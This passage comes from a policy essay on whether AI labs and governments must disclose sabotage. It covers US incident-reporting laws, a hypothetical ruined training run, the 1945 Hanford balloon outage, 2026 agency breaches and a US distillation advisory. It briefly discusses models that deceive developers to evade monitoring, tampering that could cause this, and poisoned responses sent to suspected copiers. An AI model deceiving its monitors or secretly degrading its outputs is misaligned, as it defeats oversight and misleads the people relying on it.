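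OpenAI confirmed the breach once the story was out. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, that the company had fixed the underlying security problem and had informed its board and employees the year before. ByteDance also confirmed its intern's sabotage only after other people had revealed it. The OpenAI breach stayed secret for about 15 months after the staff meeting, compared with two months after the intern's dismissal for the ByteDance sabotage. The OpenAI hacker hadn't ruined anyone's work, so fewer employees had a personal grievance to air.

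In 2024, a lab could also argue that its secrets weren't very dangerous. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm to society. By September 2026, China's minister of state security was citing one of Anthropic's models as a sign of a new danger to Chinese infrastructure. A lab would have more trouble convincing its own employees of Amodei's argument today.

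### Would the same silence be lawful now?

It probably would, at least for a private company. American regulators and legislators have written several rules on reporting incidents since the breach, and four matter most here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has one for public companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is finishing another under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal specifically with frontier AI.

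| | SEC rule | CIRCIA rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force, but contested | Not yet in force | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Public companies | Critical infrastructure organizations | Frontier developers | Frontier developers active in New York |
| To whom | Investors, through a public filing | CISA | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
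| How fast | Four business days after finding the incident material | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened |
| Does the public see it? | Yes | No | Only in anonymized annual reports | Only in anonymized annual reports |
| Does a ruined training run count? | If the cause was a cyber incident and the loss was material | Probably, if the rule covers the lab | Usually not | Usually not |

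None of these rules would clearly have forced OpenAI to disclose the breach publicly. It was a private company in 2023, so the SEC rule wouldn't have applied. Neither state law would have covered the breach, because the hacker didn't access any model weights or hurt anyone. The CIRCIA rule might eventually require a report of a similar breach, but only to CISA. State laws on leaked personal data wouldn't help much either, because engineers' discussions of model design mostly aren't personal data.

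### The only rule that informs the public

The SEC adopted its rule in July 2023, a few months after OpenAI told its staff about the hacker. If a public company decides that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, it must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect in a Form 8-K filing. The company can't put off that decision without good reason. The definition of an incident includes unauthorized activity that threatens the integrity of a company's data or systems, so it would cover corrupting a training run. It wouldn't cover the bombing of a data center, but that would be hard to hide.

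A company that files has to state that there was a setback, that someone caused it without authorization, and roughly what the damage was, but it doesn't have to say who was responsible. That may suit the government too, because the public then learns about the sabotage without an official accusation.

The US attorney general can delay a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety for up to 30 days, and then for another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a third delay can add 60 more, for a total of about four months. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. Four months could be enough to investigate an intrusion or complain privately to Beijing, but it is much shorter than the 15 months that OpenAI's breach stayed secret.

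The materiality requirement gives companies more room to avoid reporting than the delay does. If a foreign saboteur made Google lose six weeks of training, Google could argue that the loss was small beside its advertising business. A company that sold only AI models would struggle to make that argument, and its investors would care most about the loss, but it wouldn't have to file if it were private.

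The future of the SEC's 8-K requirement is uncertain. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules* links the doubts to Paul Atkins's appointment as SEC chair in April 2025. A petition to rescind the requirement, summarized by LexBlog, argues that public filings conflict with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure, and that the delay procedure is so narrow and complicated that it hinders investigations. These complaints would apply strongly to sabotage of an AI lab, because the victim might want to watch the intruder before revealing that it knew. But in January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reported that companies' lawyers still expected scrutiny of corporate cybersecurity, and the SEC doesn't appear to have withdrawn the requirement since.

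### A federal report that stays with the government

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies still don't have to file the reports it calls for. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. A government shutdown then delayed public meetings about the rule, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA held the meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*) and sent a final version of the rule to the White House on October 1. It was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

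The proposal would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, including information technology. A large AI lab would probably count, and corrupted training data or code looks like the "substantial loss of integrity" that the proposal would have made reportable. But many commenters asked for a narrower rule, and the White House hasn't released the final text. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the scope of covered organizations and incidents among the issues companies may still want to lobby on.

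The public wouldn't see these reports, because the act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. They would mainly help other labs, since a lab has little reason to warn its competitors itself. CISA could warn them about a method of sabotage without naming the first victim. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Labs can already send CISA voluntary reports, which can also be protected from disclosure, but a lab that expects leaks from Washington may prefer not to send them.

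### Why the AI laws mostly miss sabotage

SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more promising, because their authors had frontier developers in mind. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require reports of "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
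- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first item comes close to describing sabotage, but it applies only if someone is killed or hurt. Sabotaging a training run will usually just waste the developer's time and money.

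A large financial loss wouldn't make up for the lack of injuries either. The law counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic only when a model contributes to it in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. In a sabotaged training run, the model is what the attacker damages. Losses in the value of a company's shares don't count.

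SB 53 may also have a gap for unfinished models. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that number. A lab could argue that a run ruined halfway through hadn't produced a frontier model yet. No court seems to have considered this argument, and labs would rarely need it because the injury requirement already excludes most cases.

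The fourth item is more useful. It could apply to the earlier example in which China planted hidden malicious code in American training runs. If the tampering made a model deceive the engineers monitoring it, and the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, the lab would have to report it even if nobody had been hurt. California would therefore learn about some sabotage that makes models dangerous, but not about sabotage that only delays them.

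Under SB 53, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. For other reportable incidents, it has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. State officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it is exempt from public records requests. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, which is small for a company that rents $100 million worth of chips in a few weeks.

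The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

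An earlier New York text, also published by the State Senate, was broader. Its definition of a safety incident included theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, and critical failures of the controls that limit changes to a model. It required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not an injury. Some sabotage would have met that test. The final act repealed this version before it took effect.

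These definitions could change again. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to recommend, among other things, ways to expand incident reporting. On November 18 the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The federal government might instead limit state rules. The US Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years.

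### Six lost weeks

Suppose a private lab in San Francisco trains its next model on 100,000 chips in a rented data center. On Monday, December 7, 2026, its engineers conclude that somebody has been corrupting the run for six weeks, and they suspect a foreign intelligence service. No one is hurt, and the finished model would have passed the 10^26 threshold. At the price of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the lab has lost about $200 million of computing.

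The lab isn't publicly traded, so it doesn't have to report the incident to the SEC. If the cloud company that owns the data center is public and the intruder came through its systems, it would have to consider whether the incident was material. $200 million of one customer's computing probably wouldn't be material to one of the largest cloud providers, particularly if the customer still paid the bill.

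If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered the lab, the lab would have to report to CISA by Thursday, when 72 hours will have passed. The rule isn't in force, so the lab can choose whether to call CISA or the FBI. A Pentagon contract could create a separate duty, because defense contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive military information, but a cluster used to train a commercial model may not hold any.

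The lab doesn't have to report in California either, because the tampering injured nobody and produced no deceptive model. If a report were required, the deadline would be December 22. New York's law takes effect ten days after that and wouldn't require a report.

So the lab would have lost six weeks of work to a suspected foreign attack without owing any of the four reports. Small changes to the example produce different results:

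| Change to the example | Report due | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The CIRCIA rule is in force and covers the lab | To CISA within 72 hours | No |
| The tampered model deceives its monitors in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | To California within 15 days, and from January to New York within 72 hours | Not until an annual report, and without the lab's name |
| The lab is a public company and the loss is material | Form 8-K within four business days | Yes, unless the attorney general delays it |

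All these deadlines start when a company discovers something, reasonably suspects it or decides that it matters, not when the attack happens. ByteDance's engineers reportedly spent months looking for a bug, so a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have produced a report any sooner. Short deadlines might even discourage a lab's managers from writing down an early suspicion.

The lab would still have to tell some people in private. Its investors may have a contractual right to hear about major setbacks, and securities fraud law applies to private companies too, so executives raising money couldn't claim the model was on schedule. If the lab claimed on its insurance, the insurer would want an explanation. Some cyber policies exclude certain attacks by governments, which would give the lab a financial reason not to sound too sure that a foreign government was responsible.

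The lab could probably also blame "infrastructure problems" in public without breaking SB 53. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Those frameworks must cover how a developer protects unreleased weights from tampering, so the lab could face a penalty if it announced that its protections had worked as promised when it knew an intruder had got past them. A vague remark about infrastructure would not be about catastrophic risk or the lab's framework.

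### Companies, staff and reporters

If no law requires publication, the company decides first whether to disclose. If the lab in the example reasoned as OpenAI did in 2023, it would keep quiet in public because no customer had lost data. But it would also suspect a foreign government, so it should call the FBI, and the federal government would then know. By the time the Times story came out, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. A director with that background would presumably ask early whether anyone had told the authorities.

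How long the secret then lasted would depend heavily on how many people knew it. Suppose 400 employees know, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a reporter each month. The chance of at least one leak is about 45 percent over 15 months and 76 percent over three years. If the company tells only 20 people, the chance over 15 months is 3 percent. These figures are invented, and real leaks aren't independent, because one angry meeting can lead to several. But they suggest why OpenAI's openness with its staff made exposure much more likely.

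Employees who want to speak out have limited legal protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect conversations with reporters. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. New York's final act left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

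SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly for whistleblowers than for company reports, and the broader definition includes tampering with model weights that results in property damage. An engineer responsible for preventing such tampering would therefore be eligible for protection. But the law protects that engineer only for reporting that the developer violated the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger to the public. In the example, the lab's silence doesn't violate the act, so the law may not protect anything the engineer could report unless the lab had also ignored its own safety framework.

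Aschenbrenner might have been in a similar position. His job could have made him eligible, and his memo went to people with authority over him. But he would still have needed reasonable grounds to think that weak security posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, at a time when Amodei could say that stolen models probably wouldn't do much harm. The law now requires large developers to offer such employees an anonymous internal channel and to share most of the complaints with directors every quarter. That would help a board learn about poor security but wouldn't inform the public.

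Reporters therefore remain important. Unlike regulators, they can publish what they learn, and they don't have to wait for an injury or a materiality decision. But they depend on people who choose to talk and who may know only part of the story. The Times's sources, for instance, knew what executives believed about the hacker but may not have known who the hacker was.

### What closer government control would change

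Federal officials can't simply classify a private company's internal records. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. In the example, the lab's logs and its account of the lost six weeks would belong to the lab. But if the NSA traced the intrusion to a foreign agency, the government could classify that finding. The company could then announce the sabotage but not the best evidence of who did it, so America might admit an attack and go a long time without officially naming a culprit.

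A government contract could also keep the sabotage itself secret. If the lab were training a model for the military, the government could treat the project's failures as classified, and employees with security clearances would risk prosecution for discussing them. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause might override a report that California would otherwise require. SEC rules also forbid companies from putting classified information in their filings, and that ban doesn't expire after four months.

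Government control would also change who knows about sabotage. Classified projects usually limit information to people who need it, which would make a leak from the lab less likely. But officials, contractors and members of congressional committees would also learn of the sabotage, and some of them might want the public to know, perhaps to win money for security or to embarrass the White House.

The effect would be largest if the government moved frontier training to its own sites and ran it as a national project. The company would have no customers waiting for a release and might not be allowed to discuss the project, and federal agencies would decide what to admit.

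## How Washington handled the Hanford outage of 1945 and the agency breaches of 2026

The United States has run a secret national technology project before. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs at remote government sites, and in March 1945 an enemy weapon briefly cut the power to one of them, Hanford. The public didn't learn of the outage until after the war.

The weapon was one of more than 9,000 paper balloons that Japan released between November 1944 and April 1945. They carried small bombs and were launched into the jet stream, a fast high-altitude wind that crosses the Pacific. Most fell into the ocean. According to the Nuclear Museum, there were about 300 recorded incidents in North America.

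### Why the censors wanted silence

At first the press covered the balloons openly. The Oregonian, Portland's main newspaper, ran the story on its front page with a picture of troops searching the woods, according to HistoryNet. On January 1, 1945, TIME reported that the FBI had found Japanese writing on one balloon showing that a factory in Japan had finished it on October 31. When a reporter asked President Roosevelt about the balloons the next day, he replied that "the first thing to do is to find out the origin of the balloons". He may have meant that nobody knew where Japan was launching them, but his answer admitted less than TIME had already published.

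That week the War Department concluded that the balloons were an offensive weapon, and the Office of Censorship asked the media to stop mentioning them. The main reason was that Japan couldn't observe the landings, so news reports would have told it which balloons had arrived and where. When a bomb exploded near Medford, Oregon, on January 4, the censors suppressed the story immediately, according to American Heritage. Stewart (2024), writing for the US Army Intelligence Center, also says the purpose was to keep Japan from learning the results of its experiment. Snopes mentions a second reported motive, avoiding a panic.

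The Office of Censorship depended on journalists' cooperation. In a letter of January 27, 1942, included in a National Security Archive file, Roosevelt told its director, Byron Price, to coordinate the press and radio in "voluntarily" withholding military information. Price's staff sent journalists a code of subjects to avoid, including damage from enemy air attacks to public utilities and to factories doing war work (the text is at American Radio History). According to UNC Press' *Secrets of Victory*, no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after learning of and understanding it.

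The effect of the silence is harder to judge. EBSCO credits it with convincing the Japanese that the weapon had failed. History News Network reports that Japanese officials searched the American press for mentions of the balloons, found none and gave up. Their search must have been incomplete, since TIME, Newsweek and The Oregonian had all covered the story. American forces were also hitting Japan's supply routes and launch sites by then. The silence probably helped to end the campaign, but Japan might soon have had to stop anyway.

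### The power cut at Hanford

On March 10, 1945, a balloon landed on a high-voltage line at Toppenish, in Washington state, causing a fireball that cut the power. The grid's largest customer was the Hanford site, where the Manhattan Project made plutonium. The physics conference abstract *The Japanese aerial attack on Hanford Engineer Works* describes how this disrupted power to Reactor B, which by July had made enough plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb.

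A reactor can overheat if it loses power for its cooling pumps. Inside Science's *Japanese Balloon Attack Almost Interrupted Building First Atomic Bombs* (2016) credits conservative engineering with saving the plant. Backup systems quickly restored the power, but the reactors took another three days to return to full output, according to WW2DB's *10 Mar 1945*. Reactor B had started up the previous September, so three days was about 1 percent of its running time before July.

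After censorship ended, an August 1947 article from the U.S. Naval Institute mentioned the outage, saying the power had failed "only momentarily". WW2DB states that the outage wasn't widely known for another ten years. That may be true of the general public, but the outage stayed secret for less than two and a half years.

The United States, a democracy with a free press, hid a Japanese balloon attack that had interrupted its most important weapons program. This is a precedent for hiding sabotage of an AI program, but a limited one. The country was in a total war, editors wanted to help win it, and the damage was slight. The interruption was also an accident, though the attack on the United States was deliberate. Japan couldn't have steered a balloon to Hanford even if it had known what the plant did.

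A government that already hides a project doesn't need a cover story for each of its failures, so it isn't clear that anyone had to decide to hide this outage. The request about balloons and the code's entry on public utilities already covered it, and Hanford's purpose was secret too.

### Six deaths and a limited warning

On May 5, 1945, a church group on an outing near Bly, Oregon, found a balloon on the ground. Its bomb exploded and killed five children and Elsie Mitchell, the pastor's pregnant wife. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody else died from enemy action in the continental United States during the war.

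The deaths led the military to acknowledge the balloons publicly. The Army Heritage Center Foundation dates the official press release to May 22, 17 days after the explosion. The military told people to report balloons and not to touch them, and insisted that they weren't a serious threat, but it still said nothing about Hanford.

By then the warning was less risky than it would have been in January, because Japan had stopped launching balloons in April. American officials couldn't have been certain the launches had stopped, but fewer balloons were presumably arriving. So the case doesn't show that six deaths would have ended the secrecy in the middle of the campaign.

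It does show that silence can hurt people other than the attacker. Nobody had told the group in Oregon what a balloon bomb looked like. If a government AI project found tampered equipment and kept the discovery secret, a hospital or another lab might go on using the same equipment. A government might reduce that danger by doing what Washington did in May 1945, when it told people what to avoid without revealing what the balloons had hit.

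### When silence keeps an attacker guessing

Washington kept Japan from learning the results of its attack, a clear historical example of a victim worrying about what the attacker would learn from disclosure (I in the earlier decision rule). This motive would apply much more to some kinds of AI sabotage than to others.

It would apply best if the attacker had planted a fault and could not check on it. A foreign agency that had tampered with a shipment of equipment might not know whether the equipment reached an important training run. If the victim announced that it had lost six weeks of work, the agency would learn that its method worked and could use it again.

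Silence would hide much less from an intruder still inside the network or a spy on the staff, because either could watch the run fail. It would also hide little after a missile strike, which satellites can photograph. Even the effect of a planted fault might not stay secret. If everyone expected a new model in March and the lab released it in June, the attacker would have a good clue that the fault had worked.

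Keeping an attacker guessing could also backfire. Japan apparently gave up on balloons because of the lack of news, but a government that feared its rival was about to dominate the world through AI might conclude that its first attempt had failed and try something more violent. A victim might then prefer the attacker to know that the sabotage had worked, at least until it could protect itself. But it would be hard to reveal this without also showing the attacker that the method was worth repeating.

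### The breaches of November 2026

The federal government had much less control over the news in November 2026, when reporters revealed breaches at three of its agencies within a week.

The Agriculture Department came first. On Monday, November 16, its farm-programs branch told staff about a security breach and shut down systems for mapping, payments and contracts, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). After reporters obtained an internal email, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) broke the story on Thursday in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*. But two former officials told NBC that the department had first notified employees on Thursday. They may have meant employees outside the branch.

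Richard Fordyce, the under secretary in charge of the branch, soon confirmed the attack on the record, telling reporters that it was a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update". A series of outages had just hit banks, airlines and government agencies, and federal officials had told Congress on Wednesday that those outages seemed to come from technical problems and maintenance, according to Inland News Today's *USDA cyber breach adds to growing US tech turmoil* (2026). Fordyce could have let people assume that his branch's outage had the same causes, but farmers were waiting for their money and wanted an explanation.

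News of the FBI breach came out even faster. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) cites unnamed sources who dated the attack on the center to Thursday, November 19. Police across the country use this FBI database to check for warrants, stolen cars and missing people. CNN revealed the breach on Friday night, citing two people briefed on the investigation, according to *FBI Investigating Suspected Breach Of National Crime Database* (International Business Times, 2026).

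The FBI declined to comment on Saturday, but President Trump told Fox News, "We just heard about it and I will say that it's not good" (ABC News, *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, 2026). On November 24, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an active investigation. He wouldn't say who was responsible or what they had taken (Starks, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, 2026). He said that the bureau had released what it was "permitted to at this time" and would publish the rest through the Justice Department or Congress.

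The same day, The New York Times revealed a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that the CIA declined to comment. But an unnamed CIA official told the Washington Examiner that the agency had resolved "a disruption to an unclassified network," according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). By calling it a "disruption," the official acknowledged a problem without saying that anyone had caused it.

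#### Has anyone officially blamed China?

As of the evening of December 4, none of the agencies had publicly stated who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). That day the Times reported that unnamed American officials were now "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out all three intrusions. By the standard used for the hypothetical lab at the start, their statement is an accusation but not an official attribution.

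The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer, originally for cyber defense. Its origin proves little about who used it, because the tool is open source. Private companies have been more willing than the government to link its use to China. Microsoft said on November 25 that the China-linked group Salt Typhoon and others had used it, and CrowdStrike had described a China-connected group using it against more than 200 organizations. As far as IANS reports, neither company attributed the three agency breaches to those groups.

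On November 30, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert about tools like Artex. The agency confirmed that it had responded to "numerous incidents", including some at federal civilian agencies, but named no victims and blamed no country. As the government had in its balloon warning of May 1945, CISA told people what to look for but did not disclose the results.

A Chinese Embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, told the Times that Beijing opposed using cybersecurity issues "to smear China". The closest Trump came to an accusation was a general remark shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in November: "We spy on China; they spy on us." He has little reason to make a scandal of something he says both countries do.

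Washington may still formally name China. Two years ago it blamed Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, for a long intrusion into American telecom networks. On December 4 the FBI breach had been public for only about two weeks, and the Times reported that it was still unclear how serious any of the three breaches was.

### Secrecy in 1945 and 2026

| | Hanford outage | Agriculture Department | FBI crime database | CIA and intelligence director's office |
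|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | By August 1947 | November 19, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| Time until then | Months or years | Three days after the staff notice | About one day after the attack | Unknown |
| How it came out | After censorship ended | Internal email | Unnamed people | Unnamed people |
| Early official wording | None | "Cyberthreat" | "Not good" | "Disruption", from an unnamed official |
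| Named attacker | Japan | None officially | None officially | None officially |

The most obvious difference is speed. In the earlier example of a leak from a lab, each employee had an invented 1 in 10,000 chance of talking to a reporter each month. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 0.3 percent chance of getting out on any given day. News of the FBI breach got out in roughly one day. For the secret in the example to have an even chance of getting out that fast, each person would have to be about 200 times as likely to talk.

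Those figures exaggerate how badly Washington keeps secrets, because they can't include breaches that reporters never learned about. Two of the three breaches were also harder to hide, since farmers could see that payments had stopped and thousands of police departments rely on the FBI's database. The CIA breach is more relevant to a secret AI project, because the public doesn't use the agency's analysis system and probably wouldn't have noticed anything. News of that breach still leaked, but the system held only unclassified information, and the people who talked may have thought they were doing little harm.

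The reasons for restraint were different too. In 1945 the government wanted to keep Japan from learning where its balloons had landed. That reason applies less to a hacker who has copied files and already knows what they contain. Patel gave the investigation as his reason, and it may well have been the only one. Officials could also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or a quarrel with Beijing around the summit, but nobody has shown that either concern affected what they said.

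Officials in both periods avoided saying more than they had to about the attacker or the damage. But in 2026 they could no longer decide whether the public heard about the attack at all.

### Could a government AI project keep a secret?

A national AI project would have no customers, and its staff would risk prosecution if they talked. If its purpose were also secret, as Hanford's was, outsiders wouldn't know what it was supposed to produce or when.

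But Washington couldn't count on anything like the Office of Censorship today. The United States isn't at war with China, and many journalists would think the public should know about a failure at a huge government AI project. They might still agree to delay a story, as the Times did when it held its report on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for about a year after the Bush administration objected. Such agreements are much weaker than a code that covers the whole press, because an official frustrated with one newspaper can take the story to another.

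Physical damage would be the hardest to hide. Hanford was the biggest customer on its grid, and a large AI site could be too, so the utility's operators would notice if the site suddenly stopped drawing power. A fire would be visible from the road and from space. But a corrupted training run uses as much electricity as a good one, so the site would look normal from outside.

Trouble with a classified system can still become public. In November, an internal NSA system for sending classified messages had technical problems, and ABC News reported them within the week. The Trump administration attributed many of that month's outages to system upgrades, but Starks listed the NSA among the agencies that had suffered intrusions. If a classified AI cluster failed and the news got out, people might suspect an attack even if the cause was a bad upgrade.

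The secret could also get out through Congress. After the Times report of December 4, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee demanded that Trump protect government networks and "Rebuild CISA". An attack can therefore rally support for the president's opponents, who can cite it as proof that he neglected security. That gives a White House a reason to hide an attack and its critics a reason to reveal it.

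But the secret might not need to last very long. The Hanford secret had to last only about five months before the war ended. Suppose 1,000 cleared people knew that someone had sabotaged a government training run, and each had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of talking each month. The chance of a leak would be about 39 percent after five months, 70 percent after a year and 97 percent after three years. If the project could retrain the model within five months, it would have a reasonable chance of hiding the setback until it no longer mattered much, but it would be very unlikely to hide the setback from the next administration. People with real clearances might be much less likely to talk than this, but the leaks of November 2026 are a reason not to assume so.

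The government might also fail to discover the sabotage. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) cites an NPR estimate that the FBI's field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their counterintelligence positions. The people in those positions would look for a spy on the project's staff. If they missed one, officials could sincerely tell Congress that a technical fault had ruined the run.

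## The American accusation of September 2026 against six Chinese AI companies

Washington hadn't officially said who broke into its agencies in November 2026, but two months earlier it had readily accused Chinese companies of copying American AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation on September 8 in a joint document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

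They alleged distillation, not sabotage. Since at least late 2024, they said, the six companies had sent millions of requests to American models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and used the answers to train their own models. To get around American companies' geographic restrictions, the Chinese developers had bought access from gray-market resellers and shared premium subscriptions among whole teams. MiniMax had also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

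The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording is cautious, because a government can be aware of something without ordering it or helping, and the agencies called even the awareness only likely.

These agencies routinely accuse Chinese hackers in public. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists another advisory on October 8 about hackers linked to the Chinese government. The administration also doesn't seem to have worried that accusations of copying would harm its diplomacy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar White House accusation in April, the month before President Trump went to Beijing. The September advisory came shortly before further planned talks with Xi Jinping.

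### How good is the evidence?

For the companies they discussed most fully, the agencies said which American models each had copied, roughly when, and for which skills. They gave little proof of these claims and didn't show the account records or traffic behind them.

At least one of the lists can't be right as written. The agencies claimed that DeepSeek copied a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its sister model V3. The dozen includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which DeepSeek couldn't have copied by then because they came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025 but later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the list. Perhaps the agencies combined several campaigns into one.

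Other sources provide better support for the basic accusation. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI and Google described similar activity. Toner, a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation (Toner 2026). Much of this evidence comes from the American companies, which have a commercial interest in the matter but are the only ones with the logs.

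The agencies' larger claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies badly wanted the answers but don't measure how much the answers helped. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders have trouble measuring the gain. "Distillation" also covers very different activities. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that a developer can use a stronger model's outputs throughout the later stages of training or just to transfer one skill, such as mathematical reasoning.

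### Beijing's reply

Two Chinese ministries answered the next day. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of trying to monopolize computing power. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

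These replies are somewhat inconsistent. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a normal way for models to learn from one another, and in July it had said that many American companies distill Chinese models. Both statements sound more like excuses than denials. If Chinese labs did rely heavily on American models, Mao's explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete.

Even so, the foreign ministry had been much quieter after the attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025. It may find it easier to reject a public accusation than to make one. Neither ministry had to say in the September reply that anything had gone wrong at a Chinese company, either.

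### Answers that spoil the copy

The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. This is closer to sabotage than anything the agencies accused China of doing. Mahmood describes related defenses, including data poisoning, and mentions speculation that Claude Code already sends fake training data to suspected copiers.

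If a Chinese lab trained on such answers, an American company would have deliberately made a Chinese model worse. The lab would be in much the same position as a sabotage victim, though most Americans would call this self-defense because the lab took the answers without permission. The lab would also have an extra reason to keep quiet, because it couldn't complain without admitting that it had been copying. The foreign ministry would struggle to complain on its behalf after crediting China's success to self-reliance.

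American defenses may already have delayed one Chinese model. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but didn't, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. These safeguards may have blocked Z.AI's requests without altering any answers. Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the reporters. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing and much smaller model, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size. Someone following only the company's announcements might not have learned of GLM-5.5's delay.

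The accusation doesn't seem to have ended the copying. In mid-November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) still described China's use of distillation as broadening.

### Why it is easier to admit being copied

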